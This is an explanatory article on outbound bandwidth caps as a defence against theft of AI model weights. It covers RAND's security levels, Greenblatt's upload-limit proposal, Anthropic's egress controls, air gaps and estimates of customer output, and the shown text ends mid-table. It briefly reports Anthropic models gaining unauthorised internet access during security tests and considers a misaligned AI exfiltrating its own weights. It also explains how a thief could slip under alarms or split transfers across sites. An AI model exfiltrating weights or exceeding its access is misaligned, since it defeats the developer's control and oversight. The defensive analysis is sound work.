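# Outbound bandwidth limits and the size of stolen model weights

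## Model weights, their size, and the case for limiting outbound traffic

An egress cap limits how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A company that develops advanced AI models can put such a cap on the machines that hold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, so a thief who has broken into those machines still has to transfer a very large file at a restricted rate. This slows the theft and gives the company's security staff longer to notice it and cut the connection, though it doesn't prevent the break-in itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a control of this kind in May 2025.

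How much time the company gains depends on how low it can set the cap while still serving its customers, and on how small the thief can make the stolen file.

### What a thief gains

A large language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model does what its developer wants. After that, anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (which number goes where in the calculation) can run the model.

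Most of what a developer has spent on a model therefore ends up in one set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

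The thief also escapes the safeguards that a developer can run on its own machines, such as logging requests, filtering questions and answers, and suspending customers who try to misuse the model. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, noted that users can run models with published weights without sharing any data with the developer, which helps confidentiality but also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen copy, which the thief can also train further to make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

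The developer also cannot recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

### Why the servers stay connected

Disconnecting the machines would stop a theft over the network. A developer can do this for some work, for example by keeping researchers who need direct access to the weights in a closed room with no outside connection. It cannot disconnect the servers that answer customers, because they must hold the weights in memory to compute each piece of an answer and then send the answers out. RAND made this need for online access one of its starting assumptions about commercial models. The weight store, meaning all the machines that hold a model's weights, therefore includes computers with a permanent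 connection to the outside world.

However, that path can have limited bandwidth. Customers need a great many answers from the model but don't need its weights, and a thousand-word answer in plain English takes up roughly 6 kilobytes.

### From parameter count to days

The size of the weights follows from two figures, the number of parameters and the average storage given to each, or bits per parameter:

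size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits each, it would take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Developers of leading models often don't disclose the parameter count, so outsiders work with estimates. RAND relied on an estimate that GPT-4's weights were terabytes in size.

Few of the things that intruders usually steal are anywhere near this size. A set of 100,000 emails averaging 20 kilobytes each comes to 2 GB, a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model, and on most corporate networks it would be hard to notice in a morning's traffic. Source code is usually small too. Some secrets can be stolen with almost no use of a network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, some of which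 a person can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a glance at a screen. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect secrets like that, but it suits weights because a thief needs so much of the file before it is useful.

The file as it sits on the developer's disks is not necessarily what the thief has to move. The payload is the data a thief must carry out to end up with a useful model, and it can be a good deal smaller than the original. With that distinction in place, the time a theft takes is a simple division:

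days needed = payload ÷ daily egress available to the thief

Under a cap of 100 GB a day, stealing a 2 TB payload takes 20 days. That rate is about 9 megabits per second, less than many household connections carry. On an uncapped line of 10 gigabits per second, the same theft would take under half an hour. The 2 GB of emails would take about half an hour even under the cap.

A thief can use at most the full outbound cap, and usually less, because customers' answers take up part of it. If the thief can use only a fifth of the 100 GB without drawing attention, the theft takes 100 days instead of 20. But shrinking the payload tenfold has the same effect as raising the cap tenfold, and would cut the 20 days to two.

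A bandwidth cap that delays the theft by 20 days also gives the developer time to detect the intruder, but it does not protect the weights if detection takes a month. A delay of years could help even without detection, because the model may be out of date by the time the last piece arrives.

### The upload-limit proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, worked out the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024). He expected that people in the field already knew the basic proposal, and he credited several colleagues, including Buck Shlegeris, Beth Barnes and Fabien Roger, though he was not sure who had thought of which part.

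Upload limits appealed to Greenblatt because they could work after other defences had failed. Passwords, software updates and access rules are all meant to keep an intruder from reaching the weights, but a capable intruder needs to find only one gap. A limit on total uploads can work even when the intruder has full control of the servers that run the model, as long as the intruder doesn't control the equipment that counts and restricts outgoing data. That equipment does one simple task, so a developer can build it separately and check it thoroughly. He wanted to guard against both people who want to misuse the model and a misaligned AI system that tries to get its own weights out.

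In the strong form of the proposal, the developer keeps total uploads over the model's working life below the size of the weights, so a complete copy cannot leave over the network. This is possible only if customers need very little data. Greenblatt estimated that the outgoing data for a company's best model, before any effort to reduce it, would probably exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude. In the weak form, total uploads exceed the size of the weights, but a thief still has to take over a large share of that traffic. Faking that much customer traffic for weeks is conspicuous, and hiding data in real answers risks making them worse, which readers may notice.

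Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out all theft of the weights except by defeating the data centre's physical security, such as by walking out with a storage drive. He gave about a 60% chance that serious work on restricting uploads and compressing the model's answers would make a useful line of defence, even without firm guarantees. These are one person's guesses, and he wrote in the same post for Redwood Research that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the text. He thought the companies' unpublished figures on customer traffic would matter most to the answer. He also noted that even if upload limits stop an intruder from removing the model, the intruder may still run it, unmonitored, on the developer's own hardware. He considered this bad, though probably much less bad than losing the weights.

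He later became somewhat less hopeful. In a note added to the post, he observed that developers, OpenAI in particular, had moved towards smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters in total. At 16 bits each, they would take up 200 GB, which could be sent out in two days at 100 GB a day. But he also noted that models of this type produce long stretches of intermediate reasoning that the customer does not usually need to receive, so outgoing traffic per unit of computation falls as well.

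### RAND's security levels

A bandwidth cap that would stop a disgruntled employee may not stop an intelligence agency. People usually describe this difference using five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND researchers defined after interviewing more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to withstand and the measures it would probably need to do so. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it. Explicit limits on the volume of data leaving the weight store begin at SL3.

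| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | RAND's example of a volume limit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | None |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Under 1% of the weights' size per year, where staff run their own code on the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | About 5% of the weights' size per year, across all connections together |
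| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB per month from a completely isolated network, by any route |

The SL3 and SL4 limits cover different traffic, so the higher percentage at SL4 is not necessarily a looser limit. The SL3 limit is one of three options for controlling a company's own staff, and it excludes answers sent to customers. At SL4 every continuous connection counts, including those serving customers. For a 2 TB model, 5% a year is 100 GB, which the thief in the earlier example sends out in one day. At that yearly limit, a full copy would take 20 years. The SL5 figure applies to a network with no outside connection, where RAND expected training and some research to take place, and it includes discs and paper carried out by hand. For customer service at SL5, RAND proposed tamper-proof hardware that cannot output the weights, but knew of no existing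 example. Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND also said that developers should not calculate these limits from the size of the file on disk. Models still perform decently with 4 bits per parameter, so a thief might copy only 4 bits of each. Many models also use only some of their parameters for any given token (the mixture-of-experts design), and RAND thought that a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter from 2 TB to 125 GB, a sixteenth of its original size. RAND expected that thieves might find ways to shrink the weights further, and advised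 developers to assume an "effective" size at least ten times smaller than the real one, and preferably smaller still.

How long a theft takes depends on which size the developer uses to set the limit. If the annual limit is 5% of the full 2 TB, 100 GB can leave each year, and a thief who needs only 200 GB can finish in two years. If the limit is 5% of the effective 200 GB, only 10 GB can leave each year, and the theft again takes 20 years.

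One of RAND's illustrations for SL3 gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB of output a month and suggests a ceiling of 50 accounts. One researcher who misused the whole quota would remove 12 GB a year, a little over 1% of a 1 TB model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove 600 GB a year, and would have an effective copy of 100 GB after two months. The 1% limit therefore has to apply to all the accounts together, as RAND first states it.

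RAND shared Greenblatt's worry about small models and warned that rate limits might become unworkable if much smaller models gained capabilities too dangerous to let spread. Its experts already disagreed sharply about using output limits for the large models of 2024. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly disturb legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming that use. Part of the disagreement is about how much output legitimate use requires. The SL4 allowance of 100 GB a year is enough for about 17 million uncompressed thousand-word answers, which may be plenty for a specialised model with a few corporate customers but is very little for a public chatbot.

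## How outbound limits are enforced, and how they compare with an air gap

A developer can limit outgoing data with an alarm that goes off when the volume looks unusual, with software that holds traffic below a set rate, or with a physical link that cannot carry more than a certain amount. All three are called egress limits, but they offer very different protection against an intruder who already controls the servers that hold the weights. They also differ in how they affect the developer's own transfers of the weights, for example to a second data centre.

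### Alarms on unusual volume

An alarm compares outgoing traffic with what is normal for a given machine, destination or time of day, and alerts the security staff if the difference is large enough, but it doesn't stop the data. A thief can send a 2 TB model out over a fast uncapped line in under half an hour, so an alarm that adds up traffic once an hour might go off after the theft is over. An alarm helps against a fast theft only if another system cuts the connection automatically or the line is slow enough for a person to react.

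An intruder can also take the weights slowly. Suppose a group of servers normally sends 1 TB a day, and that total varies by about 10% from day to day. An alarm sensitive enough to catch an extra 50 GB would often go off for innocent reasons, so the developer would probably set it higher. An intruder could then take 50 GB a day without setting it off, and would have 2 TB after 40 days. In practice the alarm works like a cap whose height depends on how much normal traffic varies.

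Where outbound traffic is counted also matters. If a program on the server counts it, an intruder who controls the server can make that program report false totals. A counter in separate network equipment avoids that problem, although a slow theft may still look much like a week of heavy legitimate use.

Alarms do have one advantage over a fixed limit in that they can respond to more than volume. One gigabyte sent to an address that nobody at the company has contacted before may be more suspicious than 100 GB sent to a large customer.

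### Software throttles

A throttle is a rule that delays or drops outgoing data above a set rate. Operators can set it on the server, in a firewall or router, or in the network settings of a cloud account. Unlike an alarm, it works immediately and doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert.

Software can also enforce a quota, which caps the total data sent in a day or month. A quota can be tighter than a rate limit because customer traffic rises and falls. If customers need 5 megabits per second at the busiest hour but only 2 on average, a rate limit has to allow 5. A thief could then use the spare capacity, which averages 3 megabits per second, or about 32 GB a day. A daily quota set slightly above the usual total would leave the thief much less.

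An intruder who runs into an outbound limit will try to change it. If the server enforces the limit, control of the server is enough, but changing a limit on a separate gateway takes an administrator's account for the gateway or a flaw in its software. In a cloud account, the gateway may be just a group of settings, which an administrator who manages the servers may also be able to change. The developer therefore has to separate permission to manage the servers from permission to change the gateway. Otherwise, a single stolen account defeats both the server's protections and the limit that was meant to hold if they failed.

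Many companies also use an allowlist, which permits traffic only to approved destinations. An allowlist doesn't limit volume, so a thief who can reach any approved destination can send a full copy of the weights there. It also gives little protection if an approved destination is a service where outsiders can open accounts. Allowlists and bandwidth limits work well together, because a short list of destinations makes it easier to set a sensible limit for each.

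### Links that cannot carry more

The strongest limit is a hardware link with a low maximum speed that is the only path out of the weight store. A link rated at 1 megabit per second carries at most 10.8 GB a day, whatever software runs at either end, so a 2 TB payload would take at least 185 days. RAND's example of 50 GB a month for a completely isolated network corresponds to a link of about 150 kilobits per second running continuously.

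An intruder who controls the servers can use all of such a link's capacity but cannot increase it. Sending data out faster requires another route, such as a second cable, a wireless connection, a maintenance port or a person with a storage drive. The protection therefore depends on the developer finding and closing all of these routes, which requires inspecting the building as well as the settings.

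A physical link can't enforce a monthly quota, and its capacity can't increase on a busy day. If the number of customers doubles, someone has to install new equipment. But the limit only needs to apply to outgoing data, so questions, documents and new software can still come in over a fast connection.

### When the developer moves the weights

Developers copy their weights on purpose fairly often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company offers its main commercial models directly and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each new model has to reach the data centres behind all these services. A cap that delays a thief by 20 days would delay each of these deliveries by as long, and few companies would accept that for a product launch.

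Each method handles a legitimate large transfer differently. With an alarm, the staff note that the transfer is coming and ignore the alert. With a throttle, an administrator lifts the limit for a particular destination and period. With a slow physical link, the staff must either carry the weights on a drive or temporarily connect a faster cable. This last procedure is the least convenient, but also the hardest for a remote intruder to imitate, because someone has to be in the room.

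Any exception to a throttle could be used to get around it, so one remedy is to require two people to approve each exception. Anthropic already has a system like this for access to the weights, which it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic didn't mention whether raising the outbound limit requires the same approval.

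Encrypting a copy of the weights protects it in transit. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from a lost drive or a poorly protected storage account, needs to steal only the key. A typical key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is too small for any practical bandwidth cap to stop. The developer needs another way to protect keys, such as hardware that uses a key without ever giving it out.

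Extra copies of the model also weaken a cap that applies to each site separately. Suppose ten sites each hold the full 2 TB model and can each send out 100 GB a day. A thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole model in two days instead of 20. To keep the original protection, the developer has to apply the 100 GB cap to all the sites combined or limit each site to 10 GB a day. The limit in RAND's SL4 example does cover all connections together, but a developer whose model runs in several companies' data centres may find that difficult to arrange.

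### Anthropic's control in 2025

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The entry for October 2024 lists 17 groups of security measures that the company planned for ASL-3. They include requiring several people to approve access to the weights and using decoys such as fake model weights, but they don't include a limit on outgoing bandwidth.

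Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed this level of protection. The first new security measure it described was an egress limit. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls and regarded many of them as best practice already established by other security-conscious organisations, but it called the egress limit "a more unique, experimental control".

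In its announcement, Anthropic described controls that limit outbound bandwidth and let security systems block traffic when bandwidth use suggests that someone may be removing the weights. The company called these controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Anthropic did not claim to have reached that point in 2025.

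To set a limit, Anthropic's staff first had to find out what data was leaving the internal systems and why. Anthropic said this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. This is plausible, because a security team that can explain most outgoing traffic has less left to investigate. This would help even if the first limits were too high to delay a thief by much.

The standard covers only some attackers. According to Anthropic, it aims to protect the weights against:

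- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights and can't request it
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic in particular.

The standard does not aim to stop state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws. It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic's policy history, the explicit exclusion for insiders covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before May 2025. The company widened the exclusion that month, when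 it also activated the standard.

This list is in some tension with the purpose of the cap. A bandwidth limit is most valuable after an intruder has got past all the other defenses, and the people most likely to do that are outside the standard's scope. The cap may still slow them, but Anthropic does not promise that it will slow them enough.

### What Anthropic has said since

The February 2026 report covers the egress limit in one sentence, in a list of ten notable security controls. Anthropic described network restrictions that limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments, making the removal of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to notice. The description no longer includes the word "preliminary", but it also doesn't explain how the limit changed after May 2025.

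Two other items on the list support the cap. One prevents anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid a limit on ordinary network traffic. The other rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so an intruder with a stolen login has to work from inside, where the cap applies, instead of from their own computer.

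Anthropic repeated the description of the egress limit in its 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally. The assessment also describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code, such as checking that two machines can't exchange network traffic if they aren't supposed to. This is useful evidence that the company tests the separation of its networks, but a test of the egress limit would have to measure how much data an intruder could remove in a day, or how long the security team took to notice.

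The same assessment gives a reason to worry about AI intruders. Anthropic wrote that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, and that this increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. An egress limit works the same way whether a person or an AI system sends the file, provided that neither can change the limit.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), egress limits were again one of ten listed controls. The public version blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limit has a known weakness. The controls were meant to stop much the same attackers as before. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet withstand state attackers who use chains of previously unknown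 software flaws.

The company also expected the weights to become harder to protect. As the blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, describes it, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality.
- Attackers benefit from more capable AI models faster than defences improve.
- Stricter customer checks and protection against copying a model through its answers make theft of the weights more attractive by comparison.

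The first of these matters most for a bandwidth cap, because each additional provider has its own network and outside connections.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from July 2026) sets no threshold for the egress limit. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the table of planned measures describes them only as including "a number of noteworthy security controls". The table adds that the specifics may change as long as the measures stay equally or more robust, so Anthropic could replace the egress limit with something it considers at least as good.

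For more dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, so it hasn't promised to meet anything like RAND's volume limit for that level. Its own plan for when AI can automate AI research includes "moonshot" projects to find unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers, and it said in April 2026 that it had launched these projects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi described the progress reported in August on these and related goals as marginal.

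In the May 2025 documents and the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave no figure for the cap. It didn't say whether the limit applies to each site or to all of them together, how many of the systems that hold weights it covers, or how many exceptions exist. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. The company also didn't publish the result of any exercise in which testers tried to remove a model-sized file. An outsider would need at least the figure for the cap to calculate how long a theft would take, which is the payload divided by daily egress. The public evidence shows that Anthropic has the control and considers it important, but not whether it delays a thief by hours or by months.

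### A cap inside an air gap

A draft standard for SL5, published in 2026, combines a bandwidth cap with an air gap, so the protected network has no connection to any outside network. The weights are held in small protected areas of this network called weight enclaves. A physical limit at the edge of each enclave restricts how much data can pass from it to the rest of the network. Larger transfers use encrypted physical media.

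Limiting traffic is useful even on a network that nobody outside can reach, because people still work on it, and some of them may be disloyal or have compromised computers. Without the inner limit, anyone who could copy the weights from an enclave to a workstation would then only have to get a drive out of the building. With the limit, collecting a complete copy on the workstation takes a long time, and the thief still has to carry it out. In Anthropic's arrangement, the systems are connected to the outside, so data that gets through the cap has already left.

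The draft states this design's assumption that a model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. This is usually true of text, but less true of some research. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 numbers for every token, stored at 2 bytes each. A researcher who records them all to study how the model reaches its answers gets 2 MB per token. A million tokens would produce 2 TB, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The researcher would have to analyse the recordings inside the enclave and take out only the results.

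New models are another exception. A model trained in one enclave and used in another has to cross the boundary in full, so it has to travel on encrypted media. The security of that transfer depends on who can obtain the key and who handles the drives.

The draft does not specify a value for the cap, so facilities that follow the same design could end up with very different amounts of protection. A 2 TB payload would take about six months to send at 1 megabit per second and about five years at 100 kilobits per second.

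In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually be necessary to keep the weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks, and that bandwidth limits were a step towards this. Before a company can disconnect a network, it has to know which data people regularly send out of it, and gradually lowering the cap forces the company to find out.

### Where an air gap does better, and where it doesn't

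An air gap stops theft over a network better than a bandwidth cap does, but a model can also be misused or lost in other ways. The table compares an ordinary air gap with a cap on connected systems.

| Route | Cap on connected systems | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theft over the network | Slows the thief | Blocks the thief unless someone creates a connection |
| Drive carried out of the building | No effect | No effect by itself |
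| Insider | Slows anyone who can't change the limit | Usually forces the insider to act in person |
| Misuse of the model in place | Almost no effect | Keeps outsiders away, but not people inside |
| Weights held by a cloud company | Depends on who controls the network equipment | Rules out ordinary online service |

An air gap has to be physical, because a network isolated only by its settings can become connected by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another company, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incidents didn't involve the theft of weights, but they show that settings can fail by accident. A slow physical link would not have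 kept the models off the internet, but it would have limited how much data they could send.

Neither an outbound limit nor an air gap prevents someone from carrying out a drive. A matchbox-sized device can easily hold two terabytes, and copying that much data takes minutes or hours. An air gap may bring more drives into the building, because staff use them for transfers that would otherwise go over the network. The facility needs locked ports, searches, and records of every drive that enters or leaves. The inner cap in the SL5 draft helps with theft from a workstation, but not if the thief removes a drive from the enclave itself.

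How well an outbound cap restrains insiders depends on what each person can change. An engineer who can only query the model is subject to the cap like anyone else, but one who administers the gateway can raise it, and a manager who approves large transfers can approve a fraudulent one. Requiring two people for either action makes abuse harder. An air gap adds a different protection, because the insider usually has to be present and take a personal risk. A foreign intelligence agency can't take the weights from abroad with a stolen password, although it can still recruit or threaten someone on the staff.

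A cap gives the least protection against people who use the model without stealing its weights, because they need to take out only its answers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 to get a key for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks, and a cap sized to stop the theft of a multi-terabyte file would not have prevented this. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that the contractors had not reached any weights.

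An air gap keeps remote users like these away from the model, but it can also make it harder for the developer to monitor how the model is used. Anthropic offers versions of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and connect from accredited networks. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was not monitoring their use of these models. There may be good reasons for this, since the work is classified, but it means someone other than the developer has to notice misuse.

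### Weights in other companies' data centres

Much of the case for a bandwidth cap assumes that the thief doesn't control the equipment that enforces it. That assumption is less certain when another company owns the data centre where the weights are stored. That company can install cables, replace network equipment and open the servers. If its staff are the thieves, a limit set in the customer's account may not restrict them, and they may be able to take the weights without using the network.

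In 2025 this led to a public dispute about whether Anthropic was keeping its own commitments. A critic outside the company pointed out that the ASL-3 standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with no explicit exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all host Claude. The critic argued that such a team, with the backing of a senior executive, could have almost unlimited physical access to machines that process the weights, and that a competent team could probably extract them. On this reading, Anthropic was violating its policy.

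The critic thought such a theft was unlikely. They estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and didn't consider Anthropic's choice of providers especially reckless. They objected that the policy promised something Anthropic could not deliver. Others thought 6% was too high, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lose far more than it could gain.

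Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for these partners. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. His reply explains what Anthropic requires, but it gives outsiders no way to check how well those requirements work against the owner of the building.

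A second Anthropic employee first argued that the threat was out of scope, because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. That argument depended largely on who counts as an insider. The critic and several other readers understood the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. The Anthropic employee thought it could include people at partner companies, and cited a US government definition of insider threats.

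But this reading could exclude many people at the cloud companies from the standard, because the policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* the weights, and that may include everyone who can physically reach the servers. The Anthropic employee replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording. He believed the company was highly protected against partner employees who had physical access but no authorisation, though he added that this wasn't his decision and he didn't know all the details. He also said he would push for clearer text in the next version.

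Participants also disagreed about a technical point. One argued that physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read its memory. Amazon, for instance, designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can log in and see a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting around such protections. The critic also noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, and took this as a sign that existing ones fell short. Both can be right, because protections that stop a single dishonest technician may not stop a team with the company's full support.

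The role of the bandwidth cap is unclear from the documents of the time. Anthropic said that partners had to implement equivalent security controls. Its examples included multi-party code review, separation of systems, audit logs and protection against insiders, but not a limit on outgoing bandwidth. The deputy security officer's statement suggests that partners do have to apply such a limit, or something equivalent, but Anthropic has not explicitly said so.

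In a February 2026 report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, but did not say whether this included the staff of cloud companies, so the argument remains unsettled. Anthropic also said it had dropped the lists of required controls in earlier versions of its policy because it found them too rigid. Outside critics now have fewer specific promises to compare with what the company does.

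## How low the limit can go while customers are served

A developer can't set the cap below the amount of data that must leave the weight store in ordinary business. If customers' answers total 200 GB a day and the cap is 150 GB, a quarter of the answers don't get through on time, and saving them for the next day makes the queue longer. The developer can lower this minimum by keeping inside any data that doesn't need to leave and compressing the rest.

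### What has to leave and what can stay

An outbound limit doesn't count the text customers send in, which is most of the text a model handles. A customer who wants a contract summarized may send 30,000 words and get 300 back, and an AI agent working on a program reads the same files many times for every few lines it writes. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg (2026) looked at how about 20 colleagues in AI safety used models through agents and other programs. He estimated that the group received 5 GB a week from the models and sent them about 20 times as much.

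A model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside as well, but the finished answers have to leave. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, so that the user doesn't have to wait. Each piece travels in a packet with addresses and other control information, which on the internet take up at least 40 bytes. A token stored as a number takes about 2 bytes, so a service that sent every token in its own packet would send 21 times as much data as the answer contains. This overhead may explain part of Rinberg's 5 GB, which comes to 250 MB per person per week, the size of 40,000 thousand-word answers.

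Greenblatt suggested bundling the answers to save bandwidth. One message could carry the next ten tokens for each of 128 customers, with a short number to identify the batch. A relay outside the cap would unpack it and send each customer an ordinary reply. Users would see the text arrive in slightly larger chunks. Bundling would reduce traffic on the link between the servers and the relay, where the cap applies, but the developer would have to write its own network protocol for that link.

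Logs also use outbound bandwidth. Developers record requests for billing, finding faults and spotting misuse. A 500-token answer takes up about 1 KB as token numbers, and good compression can reduce it to roughly 90 bytes. If the server also sends out a 1 KB log entry for each answer, the logs use more than ten times as much of the cap as the compressed answers. Most of these records can stay inside the network, where staff can search them, and billing needs only a customer number and a token count.

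Researchers' own traffic is harder to estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. These figures don't measure outgoing data. The filing also describes Anthropic's computing as a single resource shared by all workloads. If researchers and customers use the same machines behind the same cap, the cap has to leave room for both, including any large recordings of the model's internal calculations. A developer that serves customers from separate machines can size the cap on those machines for answers alone.

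### How many tokens a model writes

Greenblatt based his 2024 estimate of outgoing data on how companies spend their money. A company that expects very heavy use has a reason to spend more on training first, so he thought customers would receive at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens as the model was trained on, and possibly no more than it was trained on. Developers following the usual rule of thumb at the time trained a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers receive that many tokens, and each takes 0.1 bits to send, the total is 2 bits per parameter, much less than the 16 bits in which developers often store each one. If customers receive a hundred times as many, the total is 200 bits per parameter, and a limit that allows this much data out would also allow all the weights out.

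He also worked through a specific case, a GPT-6 that didn't yet exist:

1. GPT-4 takes up about 1 TB in compressed form, and each new generation has ten times as many parameters, so GPT-6 takes up 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes.
2. Over its working life, the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. That makes 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens.
3. At 0.1 bits per token, all these books come to 8 × 10¹³ bits, or 10 TB.

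The company could then send a book to everyone on Earth, and the data sent would total only a tenth of the model's size. As a check, Greenblatt made a second estimate from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. He guessed that GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them and that volume would grow tenfold with each generation, which gave 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months for GPT-6, a quarter of the figure for the books.

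The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic. The books and the model would be the same size at 1 bit per token, and at 2 bytes per token the books would be 16 times as large as the model. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger compressed the output of some openly available models to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits seemed unlikely without further measures.

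Two years later, Rinberg made a rougher estimate for a single day. He guessed that OpenAI produced about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model was also about 1 TB, so without compression a day's answers would be as large as the model. He had no inside figures, so he started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed 2 bytes per token, and guessed that half the tokens were output and that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. But 1 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB he wrote. With his other guesses unchanged, the answer should have been 4 TB a day.

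A reader who replied to the post thought that only about 10% of tokens were output, which would bring the corrected figure back to 0.8 TB, close to where Rinberg started. But the same reader pointed to much larger volumes at Google, which processed about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2025. A tenth of that, at 2 bytes per token, is about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB for each data centre if there are ten, which is also a guess. The reader then assumed that traffic would keep doubling every two months, as it had just done, and estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, with models of 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

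More recent figures allow a better estimate. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, put OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, more than eight times OpenRouter's volume. This matches the 6 billion tokens a minute that OpenAI (2025) reported at its developer conference. The only figure for 2026 is 15 billion a minute, from a weaker source, Panto (2026), a software company that compiles statistics about OpenAI. Google reported more than 10 billion a minute through its own API in the published remarks from its *Q4 earnings call*, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. By April 2026, it was reporting 16 billion. The table converts these volumes into outgoing text, using the reader's guess of 10% output and 2 bytes per token.

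| Service | Tokens processed per day | Outgoing text per day, before compression |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | 1 trillion | 0.2 TB |
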